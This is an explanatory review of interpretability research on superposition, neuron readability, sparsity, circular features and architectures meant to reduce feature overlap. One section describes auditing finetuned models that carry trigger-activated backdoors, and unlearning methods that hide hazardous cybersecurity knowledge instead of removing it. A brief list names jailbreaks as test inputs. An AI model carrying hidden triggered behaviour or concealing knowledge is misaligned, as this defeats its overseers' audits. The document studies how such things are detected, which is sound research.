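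The two explanations can produce the same list of responses in a finished model. A researcher who sees only the list can often invent a chain of resemblances, because most pairs of concepts have something in common. Watching the neuron during training gives better evidence, since it shows whether the responses appeared in the order of the chain. Cammarata reports seeing the pattern in every case examined this way, but presents it as a working hypothesis.

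The percentage also depends on how a researcher treats weak activations. Suppose a neuron activates on 60 passages:

| Passages | Number | Activation on each | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the *Titanic* | 8 | 9 | 72 |
| About other ships | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| About unrelated subjects | 12 | 0.5 | 6 |

The *Titanic* accounts for 13 percent of the passages, 61 percent of the total activation, and all of the passages where the activation is at least half its maximum. The neuron therefore looks broad when all the passages are counted, but perfectly specific when only those with strong activation are counted.

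Cammarata describes a real *Titanic* neuron that also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines, and a Trump neuron that responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. In the small sets of neurons that Cammarata studied more closely, about 97 percent were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations. Errors in the tools can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. Some apparently unrelated activations of the *Titanic* neuron occurred where the next word was "boat", which the tool could not detect because it used only the preceding text.

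Cammarata puts little weight on the exact percentage and says the essay includes one because early reviewers wanted a rough number. In Cammarata's view, the reason several things share a neuron matters more.

### Another reading of the car circuit

Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit in *Zoom In* that spread a car feature over dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah found the circuit in 2019 and thought later layers could recover the car feature from the dog neurons.

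If so, something in a later layer should read the car feature from that combination of neurons. Cammarata now says nothing does and explains the connections as ordinary generalization and composition. The researchers had found only this one example, and Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

This removes a famous piece of evidence for superposition in a real network, but it doesn't show that superposition is absent elsewhere. Cammarata's broader case about image networks relies on retrained versions of them, while the argument about language models comes from examining their neurons directly.

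### Removing most of the activations

Tigges and colleagues, who work with Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire, tested whether weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In this model, each layer also has a shared expert that processes every token.

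In each layer, the chosen experts have a total of 4,096 neurons. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations on each token and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent. If the loss were 2, that increase would lower the probability the model typically gives the correct next token from about 13.5 percent to about 12.8 percent.

Most of a neuron's influence on later layers came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This supports judging neurons by their strong activations. But the set of strongly active neurons changes from token to token, so the result doesn't mean that the model could work without 92 percent of its neurons. An average increase of 2.9 percent could also include large errors on a few rare tokens.

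Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's role by its connections to other neurons. They trace which earlier neurons drive an activation and which later neurons it affects, then group activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with far more causal influence than the others. For instance, one neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. This definition can count activations on very different texts as one role if the same neurons are involved each time. Whether a neuron with one dominant mode counts as having one role also depends on how much influence a second mode is allowed to have.

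AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- Detection: a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would activate on a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Simulation: a model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token from the description. Putting the predictions in place of the real activations undid 73 percent of the damage from switching the neuron off, relative to the most that the test could undo.
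- Synthesis: a model used the description to write new text, which activated the neuron more strongly than any passage in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

Detection is the easiest test, because most random passages differ from the neuron's preferred texts in many obvious ways. A description such as "places in the western United States" could score well for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. Simulation is more demanding, because the rest of the model has to run on the predicted values, but it covers only strong activations. Synthesis shows that the description identifies something that activates the neuron, though an unrelated input might also activate it. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

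### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

Because a neuron has the same output vector whatever activates it, Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by the concepts that these vectors promote. To read a vector, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced. It has three steps:

1. Measure how a small change in the residual stream at one layer would change the final residual stream, at the same token and at all later ones.
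2. Average this effect over 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix J for that layer.
3. Multiply the vector by J, then convert the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, as the model does after its last layer.

The highest-scoring tokens are those that the vector makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, averaged over many contexts. For the negative pole of the "John" neuron, the lens gives "John", but an automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

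By this measure, a neuron promoted two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled. This is a strict test of one kind of superposition. In the small network trained on the fourth power of the error, each neuron served 10 to 12 features, so its output vector pushed toward many unrelated outputs. If language models computed this way, and if the J-lens could read the outputs, far more neurons should have promoted unrelated concepts.

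But the test doesn't detect mixing on the input side. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars passes if it promotes "fast" in both cases. Knowing that it promotes "fast" may be enough to predict the model's output, but explaining why the neuron was active still requires finding out whether the text was about a cat or a car.

The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token of their own, so a neuron could promote one such concept and also add something the lens can't identify. *Verbalizable Representations* reports that the lens doesn't capture most of a model's features, and that its readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. The sparse-probing study of Pythia models also found the most signs of superposition in early layers, so the output test is weakest where mixed neurons seem most likely.

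A vector's meaning can also depend on its size. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that made a language model do four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each produced one task separately but an unrelated task when added together. Hewitt trained these vectors to have such effects, so ordinary neurons may rarely behave this way. Still, the results show that the list of words a neuron promotes may not predict what it does at every activation level or in combination with other neurons.

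Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. This counters an older objection that each layer might represent concepts in its own way, making neurons from different layers hard to compare.

### Why neurons might avoid superposition

Linsefors gives theoretical reasons to expect that MLP neurons can be read individually. Superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Compression is also more necessary in the residual stream than in the MLP neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons write to a residual stream with only 4,096 dimensions, so many of their output vectors have to overlap, even if every neuron has a single clear function.

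Linsefors also cites VPD, a Goodfire method for dividing a model's parameters into components. It found fewer active components than neurons in the MLP blocks, whereas superposition among the neurons would suggest more. That evidence depends on whether VPD finds all the components. Linsefors limits the whole argument to well-trained networks that use nearly all their capacity, since a network with plenty of spare capacity has no need for compression.

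### Larger models need more neurons per token

The sparsity results of Tigges and colleagues come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured sparsity in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study found how many of the strongest neurons had to be kept on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent.

In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose about 20-fold.

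| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The families cover different ranges of size, so the last column can't be used to rank them. The fixed percentage is also slightly stricter for larger models, because they usually have a lower loss, and 2.9 percent of that is a smaller allowance.

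These numbers measure how much there is to read, not whether a given neuron has one job; 286,000 neurons could each have a clear one. At one second per neuron, an auditor would need more than three days without a break to check every neuron needed for a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model. The circuit for one task, such as subject–verb agreement, can be far smaller, but then the auditor has to know which task to look for.

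The same study qualifies the 92.2 percent figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges and colleagues removed activations only from the experts that the router chose, leaving the shared expert intact. inneratom-ai calculates that they kept about 18 percent of the active neurons, not 7.8 percent, if the shared expert is included. But when inneratom-ai ranked the neurons of all the active experts together, keeping 12 percent was enough to stay within the same limit.

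In mixture-of-experts models, a router chooses which tokens each expert's neurons process, which can make the neurons look more selective than they are. If an expert received only recipes, all its neurons would seem to specialize in food. Neurons in these models looked unusually selective because their strongest activations fell on only a few distinct tokens. In two models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for clustering similar vectors, instead of using the router's groups. The neurons then looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens.

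The router is part of the model, so a description of a neuron can still be correct for every token that reaches it. The result is mainly a reason not to assume that neurons in dense models will be equally selective. It doesn't affect the audit of Qwen3-32B, which is dense. No one has repeated the test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. The study's researchers invited Goodfire to respond and plan to test Cammarata's 90 percent estimate by labeling neurons themselves.

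### Which texts the descriptions cover

Researchers can describe only the neuron behavior that appears in the texts they test. Shone and Dunlap cite a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that the explanation of a neuron can change with the dataset. Rare roles are the easiest to miss. If a neuron has a second role that occurs on average once in 20 billion tokens, a corpus of 10 billion tokens has about a 61 percent chance of containing no example of it.

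For this reason, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which prompts and documents Goodfire's results rest on. Interpretability researchers hope to anticipate harmful behavior in unfamiliar situations, so success on familiar text may not be enough. The post suggests several harder kinds of input:

- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated environment
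- random words and phrases
- "glitch" tokens and similar sequences
- system prompts and other texts that developers emphasize late in training
- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training

It also proposes comparing each explanation with what an auditor could learn just by reading the prompt. An auditor learns little from an active Colorado neuron if the prompt already mentions Denver, but more if nothing in the prompt points to Colorado.

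The synthesis test of Tigges and colleagues partly addresses this objection, because it used new texts that produced activations beyond those in the corpus. But a model wrote those texts from the neuron's description, so they were unlikely to reveal a role the description left out.

### Do readable neurons make a readable population?

Language models seem to spread their recall of a fact over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Suppose ten neurons each raise the score for "John" by 1, and the strongest competing name has a score of 6. Switching off any three of them leaves "John" ahead, 7 to 6, and the answer changes only after five are off. No single neuron holds the fact, and a researcher who switched off one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

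Shone and Dunlap also found that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are distributed but still readable, and that several understandable paths lead to the same answer. This differs from the dense code for colored shapes, where an individual neuron's activity means little.

Still, knowing what every neuron represents doesn't always reveal what the population represents, as the binding problem in the semi-local code showed. For example, an auditor might see active neurons for passwords, hacking and first names and still not know whether the model will answer "John" or "Jack". The answer depends on the exact activations and on how later layers combine them. To show that the whole pattern is readable, researchers would have to predict the answer from the neurons' descriptions, not just find descriptions related to it.

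Predictions may also be worse for many neurons together than for one. The 73 percent recovery in the simulation test is relative to the damage from switching off a single neuron. If researchers replaced thousands of neurons with simulated ones, small errors could add up, as interference does when many features are active.

Combinations of readable neurons could also explain how a model stores more facts than it has neurons, a question Linsefors raises. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten neurons from 1,000, so each fact could have its own combination even if every neuron had one clear meaning. The weights would still have to specify the answer for each combination, as in Adler and Shavit's argument about computing chosen functions. The number of parameters would therefore limit the number of facts long before the combinations ran out.

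### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

Incomplete descriptions of neurons can still be useful. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap used neuron activations to detect harmful text, choosing the neurons by the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions of them, and their J-lens readings. This generally worked better than keyword search or a search for similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. That is reasonable for a method that needs no labels, but training a classifier is probably better when labels are available.

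Neurons did relatively better at steering, which means changing a model's behavior by adding a vector to its residual stream. Their output vectors worked about as well as vectors from trained methods. This supports Shone and Dunlap's view of a neuron as a steering vector that the model itself activates in certain contexts.

Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of finetuned models with those of the original versions. Some of the finetuned models had backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviors, and they concluded that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had. They also studied models trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped show how.

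## Do richer codes or more neurons reduce superposition in practice?

The studies of readable neurons examine trained networks as they are. Whether a different kind of network would have less superposition depends partly on what a "richer" code means. A layer could spread each feature over more of its neurons, represent several related features as one structure, or have more neurons.

The answer also depends on what researchers measure. Some measure how much feature directions overlap, some how many neurons have a clear description, and some only how well the network does its task. One of these can change while another stays the same. For example, rotating the two-neuron layer for French and dogs made both neurons hard to read without creating any overlap.

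### Spreading features over more neurons

Suppose a layer of two neurons represents three features with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first feature uses only neuron 1. Rotating all three by 15 degrees gives (0.97, 0.26), (−0.71, 0.71) and (−0.26, −0.97), so every feature now uses both neurons. The inner product of any two directions is still −1/2.

The same holds for layers of any size, because the lower bound on the total overlap of d directions in m dimensions, d(d − m)/m, doesn't depend on how many neurons each direction involves. If the features vary independently and each has its own direction, spreading each one across more of the layer's neurons can't remove the overlap when d is greater than m.

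The choice of code can change how the overlap is distributed. For example, a layer of 1,000 neurons could encode 2,000 features by giving each neuron two features with opposite signs, or by spreading every feature as evenly as possible over all the neurons.

| | Two features per neuron | Every feature on all neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Other features that overlap a given feature | 1 | 1,999 |
| Typical size of each overlap | 1 | 0.022 |
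| Sum of squared overlaps for each feature | 1 | 1 |
| Features that affect each neuron | 2 | 2,000 |

Suppose 20 of the features are active with value 1. With two features per neuron, about one input in ten contains both features of some pair, and they cancel. In the spread code, if every overlap were 0.022, even 20 contributions with the same sign would add up to only about 0.45, so a threshold of 0.5 would always identify the active features correctly. The overlaps between real directions vary more, but errors would still be rare.

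Spreading can therefore make features easier to detect, even though the total overlap is the same. However, it also means that no neuron has a short description any more.

### Several features as one structure

The bound on overlap depends on the number of features, which depends on what counts as one feature. The seven days of the week take up seven dimensions if each has its own direction at right angles to the others, but only two if they are placed around a circle. Neighboring directions on the circle are only 51 degrees apart, so the days overlap heavily when counted as seven separate features. They need not interfere if "day of the week" is treated as a single two-dimensional feature, because the angle alone determines the day.

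This works only if no two values occur at once. If a layer added the vectors for Monday and Wednesday, the sum would point in exactly the same direction as the vector for Tuesday.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a test for whether several dimensions really form one feature. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into two parts that meet either of these conditions:

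1. The parts vary independently, as the latitude and longitude of places might.
2. The parts are never active together, as when every breed of dog has its own direction.

A circle fails both conditions because its two coordinates constrain each other. If one is at its maximum, for example, the other must be zero.

Real activations seldom fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close they come. They looked for the rotation that made the two parts most nearly independent, and for the line with the largest share of points close to it. Seven exact points on a circle do not fit perfectly, since a line can pass through two of them. Points in between would make the circle more convincing, and Mistral 7B has some. It places "very early on Monday" closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday.

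Engels and colleagues used SAEs to find such structures. An SAE could describe a circle with two directions, but both would be active for most points, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Instead, it tends to learn many similar directions around the circle, so a single structure in the model can appear as many SAE features. Engels and colleagues grouped SAE features with similar directions and examined the activations that each group reconstructed. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score for irreducibility.

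They then tested whether models use the circles, with questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. They moved the model's activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a question about that other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so having the circles doesn't guarantee that a model can compute with them.

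Engels and colleagues found few other structures they could interpret. They don't know whether models contain few such structures, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether the method misses them. Under their revised superposition hypothesis, there are still far more features than dimensions, but each feature can occupy a small subspace instead of a line.

Grouping features can lower the number of dimensions they need without removing superposition. If 10,000 features formed 1,000 circles of ten, the circles would need 2,000 dimensions to avoid overlapping, instead of the 10,000 needed to give each feature its own dimension. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, the circles would still have to overlap.

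### A curve that counts characters

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, keeps track of the number of characters in the current line, a longer scale than the days of the week. The model needs this count to predict where each line ends in text with a fixed line width, but its input consists only of tokens.

Averaging the residual stream after the second layer for each character count from 1 to 150 produced a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variance among the averages. A sparse dictionary, similar to an SAE, described the same curve with ten features. Each feature was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters, and usually two or three were active at once.

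The representation could therefore count as 150 features, ten features or one. Ten directions in six dimensions can't all be at right angles to one another, so ten separate features would overlap. If the representation is instead one curved feature, the ten directions mark points along a single curve.

Gurnee and colleagues explain why a curve represents counts better than two simpler codes. Giving every count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. A straight line would take one, but if the counts were evenly spaced, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers also rescale their vectors before using them, which removes much of the difference in length. On a curve, the vectors can have similar lengths but point in different directions.

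The curve also makes it easy to compare the current count with the line width. One attention head rotates the count curve so that it lines up, with a small offset, with a similar curve for the line width, so the head responds most strongly when the line is nearly full. The cosine similarity between matching points on the two curves was at most about 0.25 before the rotation and close to 1 afterward. If each quantity were a single number, their product would grow with both, without peaking near the end of the line.

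Some interference remains because the curve has to bend back toward itself to fit into six dimensions. Each count's vector is therefore similar to those of its neighbors, opposed to those somewhat farther away, and slightly similar again to those beyond. The same pattern appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its nearest neighbors and repelled the rest. Classifiers trained to read the exact count had a typical error of five characters.

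Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses these six dimensions. Removing them increased the loss mainly where the next token was a line break, and replacing their values with those for a different count changed whether the model predicted a line break. These tests concern directions in the residual stream, so they don't show whether any MLP neuron is readable. The method also worked partly because the researchers could name the variable and sort the text by it. A curve would be much harder to recognize for a concept with no obvious scale.

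### More neurons with the same number of weights

If the number of features stays the same, adding neurons should reduce overlap. Larger networks usually have more weights too, however, which could improve them for other reasons. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, separated the two effects by adding neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. Their procedure has four steps:

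1. Train a small network until it has nearly finished learning.
2. Replace each hidden neuron with two or four new ones, and divide its inputs among them so that no two of them share an input.
3. Give each new neuron a copy of the old neuron's output weights, then remove the smallest weights until the number of nonzero weights is the same as before.
4. Continue training, and train the original network for equally long.

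The first task was to detect whether at least one of several clauses was true, where each clause was an AND of four inputs and no two clauses shared an input. If a neuron keeps a random half of its inputs, it has about a 1/2⁸, or 1/256, chance of still receiving all eight inputs of two given clauses. There are twice as many neurons, so the expected number that could mix those two clauses falls to about 1/128 of what it was.

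A random split can also separate inputs from the same clause. With eight clauses and 32 inputs, a random half contains all four inputs of a given clause only about 5 percent of the time. When a network of eight neurons is split into one of 16, the chance that no neuron receives the whole clause is roughly 40 percent. Splitting with knowledge of the clauses avoids this problem.

In an example with these numbers, the original network was 78.7 percent accurate, compared with 88.7 percent after a random split and 99.4 percent after a split that kept clauses together.

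Kong and colleagues also measured overlap in two ways. In networks that started with eight neurons and had 32 inputs, total feature capacity (the measure introduced by Scherlis and colleagues) rose from 3.9 to about 6.9, and the average cosine similarity between neurons' weights fell from 0.29 to between 0.15 and 0.17. The two kinds of split scored similarly on these measures, but the clause-aware split was consistently more accurate, so less overlap between weights evidently doesn't guarantee that the right inputs are grouped together.

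The procedure itself causes part of the change in these measures. Total capacity can't exceed the number of neurons, and the split at least doubles that limit. Two neurons with no inputs in common also have a cosine similarity of zero. The improvement in accuracy is better evidence that the split helped, because the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

The method also worked for images. The table gives the accuracy of small classifiers when the split tried to keep related inputs together. For CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, the inputs were features from a pretrained network called CLIP.

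| Images | Neurons before the split | Accuracy without split | Accuracy with split |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 3 | 63.5% | 79.1% |
| FashionMNIST | 10 | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 32.7% | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 57.8% | 65.7% |

Random splits did about as well, so the attempt to identify related inputs probably didn't find the true features. The gains were largest in the smallest networks and shrank as networks got wider. They shrank less when the number of image categories grew along with the width, as one would expect if the ratio of features to neurons matters.

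Adding neurons was not enough by itself, because networks whose new neurons could share inputs generally did worse than networks whose new neurons could not, even with the same number of neurons and nonzero weights. Kong and colleagues studied overlap and accuracy in small networks. They did not test transformers or whether people could describe the new neurons.

### Image networks across a 300-fold range of sizes

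Cammarata directly tested how readable individual neurons are by retraining versions of the image classifier InceptionV1 that differed in size by up to a factor of 300. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, the smaller versions should have had more neurons that responded to unrelated things.

Cammarata reports that neurons were broadly readable at every network size. A neuron in a small network might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds. The concepts in smaller networks were coarser but not more arbitrary. This fits the earlier experiments on Wikipedia text, where related words clustered more tightly when there were too few dimensions.

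Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames problems in the architecture that overloaded the later layers, along with weak tools for studying them. After standard improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret, even though the network's size and training data were unchanged. So the number of neurons can't have been the only reason the original ones were hard to interpret.

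These results don't show how much the feature directions overlap. A small network with a general car neuron may fail to encode the difference between a van and a taxi, as the toy networks drop features they have no room for, or it may encode the difference in a combination of neurons. Testing whether a decoder can tell vans from taxis in the small network would help distinguish these possibilities.

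### Larger language models still have overlapping directions

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue that superposition helps explain why larger language models perform better. They trained versions of the toy autoencoder on features that differed in frequency, and used weight decay to control how many features each stored.

With strong weight decay, the network stored only the most frequent features, and its loss came mainly from the features it left out. How quickly the loss fell with width depended on how common those features were. For example, if the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^1.2, the expected loss is proportional to 1/m^0.2, where m is the width, so doubling the width reduces the loss by only about 13 percent.

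When Liu and colleagues instead encouraged all feature vectors to have a length near 1, the network stored every feature with some overlap, and the loss came mainly from interference. With many more features than dimensions, the squared overlap between two directions is typically about 1/m, where m is the width, so doubling the width roughly halves the loss. The halving held for a wide range of feature frequencies. At the same width, networks with stronger superposition also had lower loss.

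They then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and used the vector with which the model computes that token's score as its direction. The average squared overlap between these vectors was roughly proportional to 1/m, and the models' losses fitted

loss = C/m^0.91 + a constant

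where C is the same for all the models, and the constant depends on the model family and the test data. The exponent is close to the value of 1 that the toy model predicts.

Some overlap was unavoidable because these models have tens of thousands of tokens and at most several thousand dimensions. With 50,000 tokens, the average squared overlap is at least about 0.0013 in 768 dimensions and 0.0001 in 8,192. Widening the model makes the overlaps smaller, but removing them all would take at least 50,000 dimensions.

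The match with 1/m is also weaker evidence than it may appear, because random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/m too. It shows that the tokens crowd the available space, but not that training arranged them in any special way. The link to loss is even less direct, because the wider models in these families also tend to have more layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth also affects loss and that they can't fully separate its effect from that of width.

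This result is compatible with Cammarata's because Liu and colleagues measured loss and the overlap among token vectors in the residual stream, while Cammarata asked whether individual neurons were readable. Linsefors likewise expects crowding in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons. A larger model doesn't necessarily have spare neurons, since inneratom-ai found that the number needed per token grows with model size.

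The two studies do lead to different advice about performance. Kong and colleagues improved accuracy by reducing overlap, while Liu and colleagues suggest that encouraging superposition could make models more efficient. When the width is fixed, the alternative to superposition is dropping features, and storing a feature with some interference is often better. But if more neurons are available for the same number of weights, a network can keep its features and reduce the interference.

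### An activation function for readable neurons

In 2022, Anthropic researchers tried to make neurons more readable by changing the activation function. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its share of a softmax over the whole layer:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for the largest numbers. SoLU therefore shrinks a feature less when it uses one neuron than when it is spread over several. Suppose a feature in a layer of eight neurons gives one neuron an input of 4 and the rest 0. SoLU reduces the 4 only to about 3.5. If the feature instead gives four neurons an input of 2 each and the rest 0, the input vector has the same length, but SoLU reduces each 2 to about 0.44.

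The researchers compared ordinary models and SoLU models of five sizes, from one layer to 64 layers and 50 billion parameters. Evaluators rated 300 neurons from each kind of model by reading passages that strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which kind of model it came from. They quickly found a clear explanation for 35 percent of the neurons from ordinary models and 60 percent of those from SoLU models.

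At first, a SoLU model performed only as well as an ordinary model 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding a normalization step after SoLU recovered most of the lost performance, but it may also have allowed superposition again. Normalization rescales the whole pattern to a standard size. If the spread-out feature is the only one active, its four small values become large again and later layers can read them. If a feature with its own neuron is also active, that neuron dominates the pattern and the four values stay small.

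The researchers therefore suspected that SoLU made some features easier to see and hid others in weak activations. Their evaluation could not rule this out, because the evaluators saw only passages that activated neurons strongly. The study measured readability and task performance but didn't directly measure how much feature directions overlapped.

### Using only some of the neurons or weights

A mixture-of-experts model adds neurons without using all of them on every token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. In principle, the router could send unrelated kinds of text to different experts, so the features of each kind would not need to share neurons with those of the others. But all the experts write to the same residual stream, so their output vectors can overlap there as much as before.

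In Cammarata's audits, dense and mixture-of-experts models had roughly similar shares of readable neurons, which suggests that adding experts doesn't by itself make neurons much more readable. But the models differed in other ways too, and the audits didn't measure overlap or compare losses. The clearest drawback of adding experts is that the model needs more memory. At 16 bits per parameter, the Qwen model's weights take up about 70 gigabytes, although the parameters used for any one token would fit in about 6.

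Another option is to train a transformer with most of its weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists such weight-sparse training among the methods for making models interpretable by design. Fewer connections make it easier to trace what a neuron responds to and what it affects, but they don't guarantee that its inputs have anything in common, as the random splits of clauses showed.

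The effect on performance depends on what stays fixed. Kong and colleagues kept the number of nonzero weights the same and gained accuracy, but their networks had more activations to compute and store. They note that any speedup would depend on the hardware and on software that handles sparse weights well.

If the number of neurons stays fixed instead, removing weights reduces capacity. In the earlier example, one million 16-bit weights could specify about 870,000 ANDs. If only 1 percent of those weights are nonzero, their values contain 160,000 bits and their positions add about 81,000, which is enough for at most about 19,000 ANDs. A weight-sparse transformer therefore needs many more neurons to match the capacity of a dense one, so an auditor would have more neurons to read, each with fewer connections.
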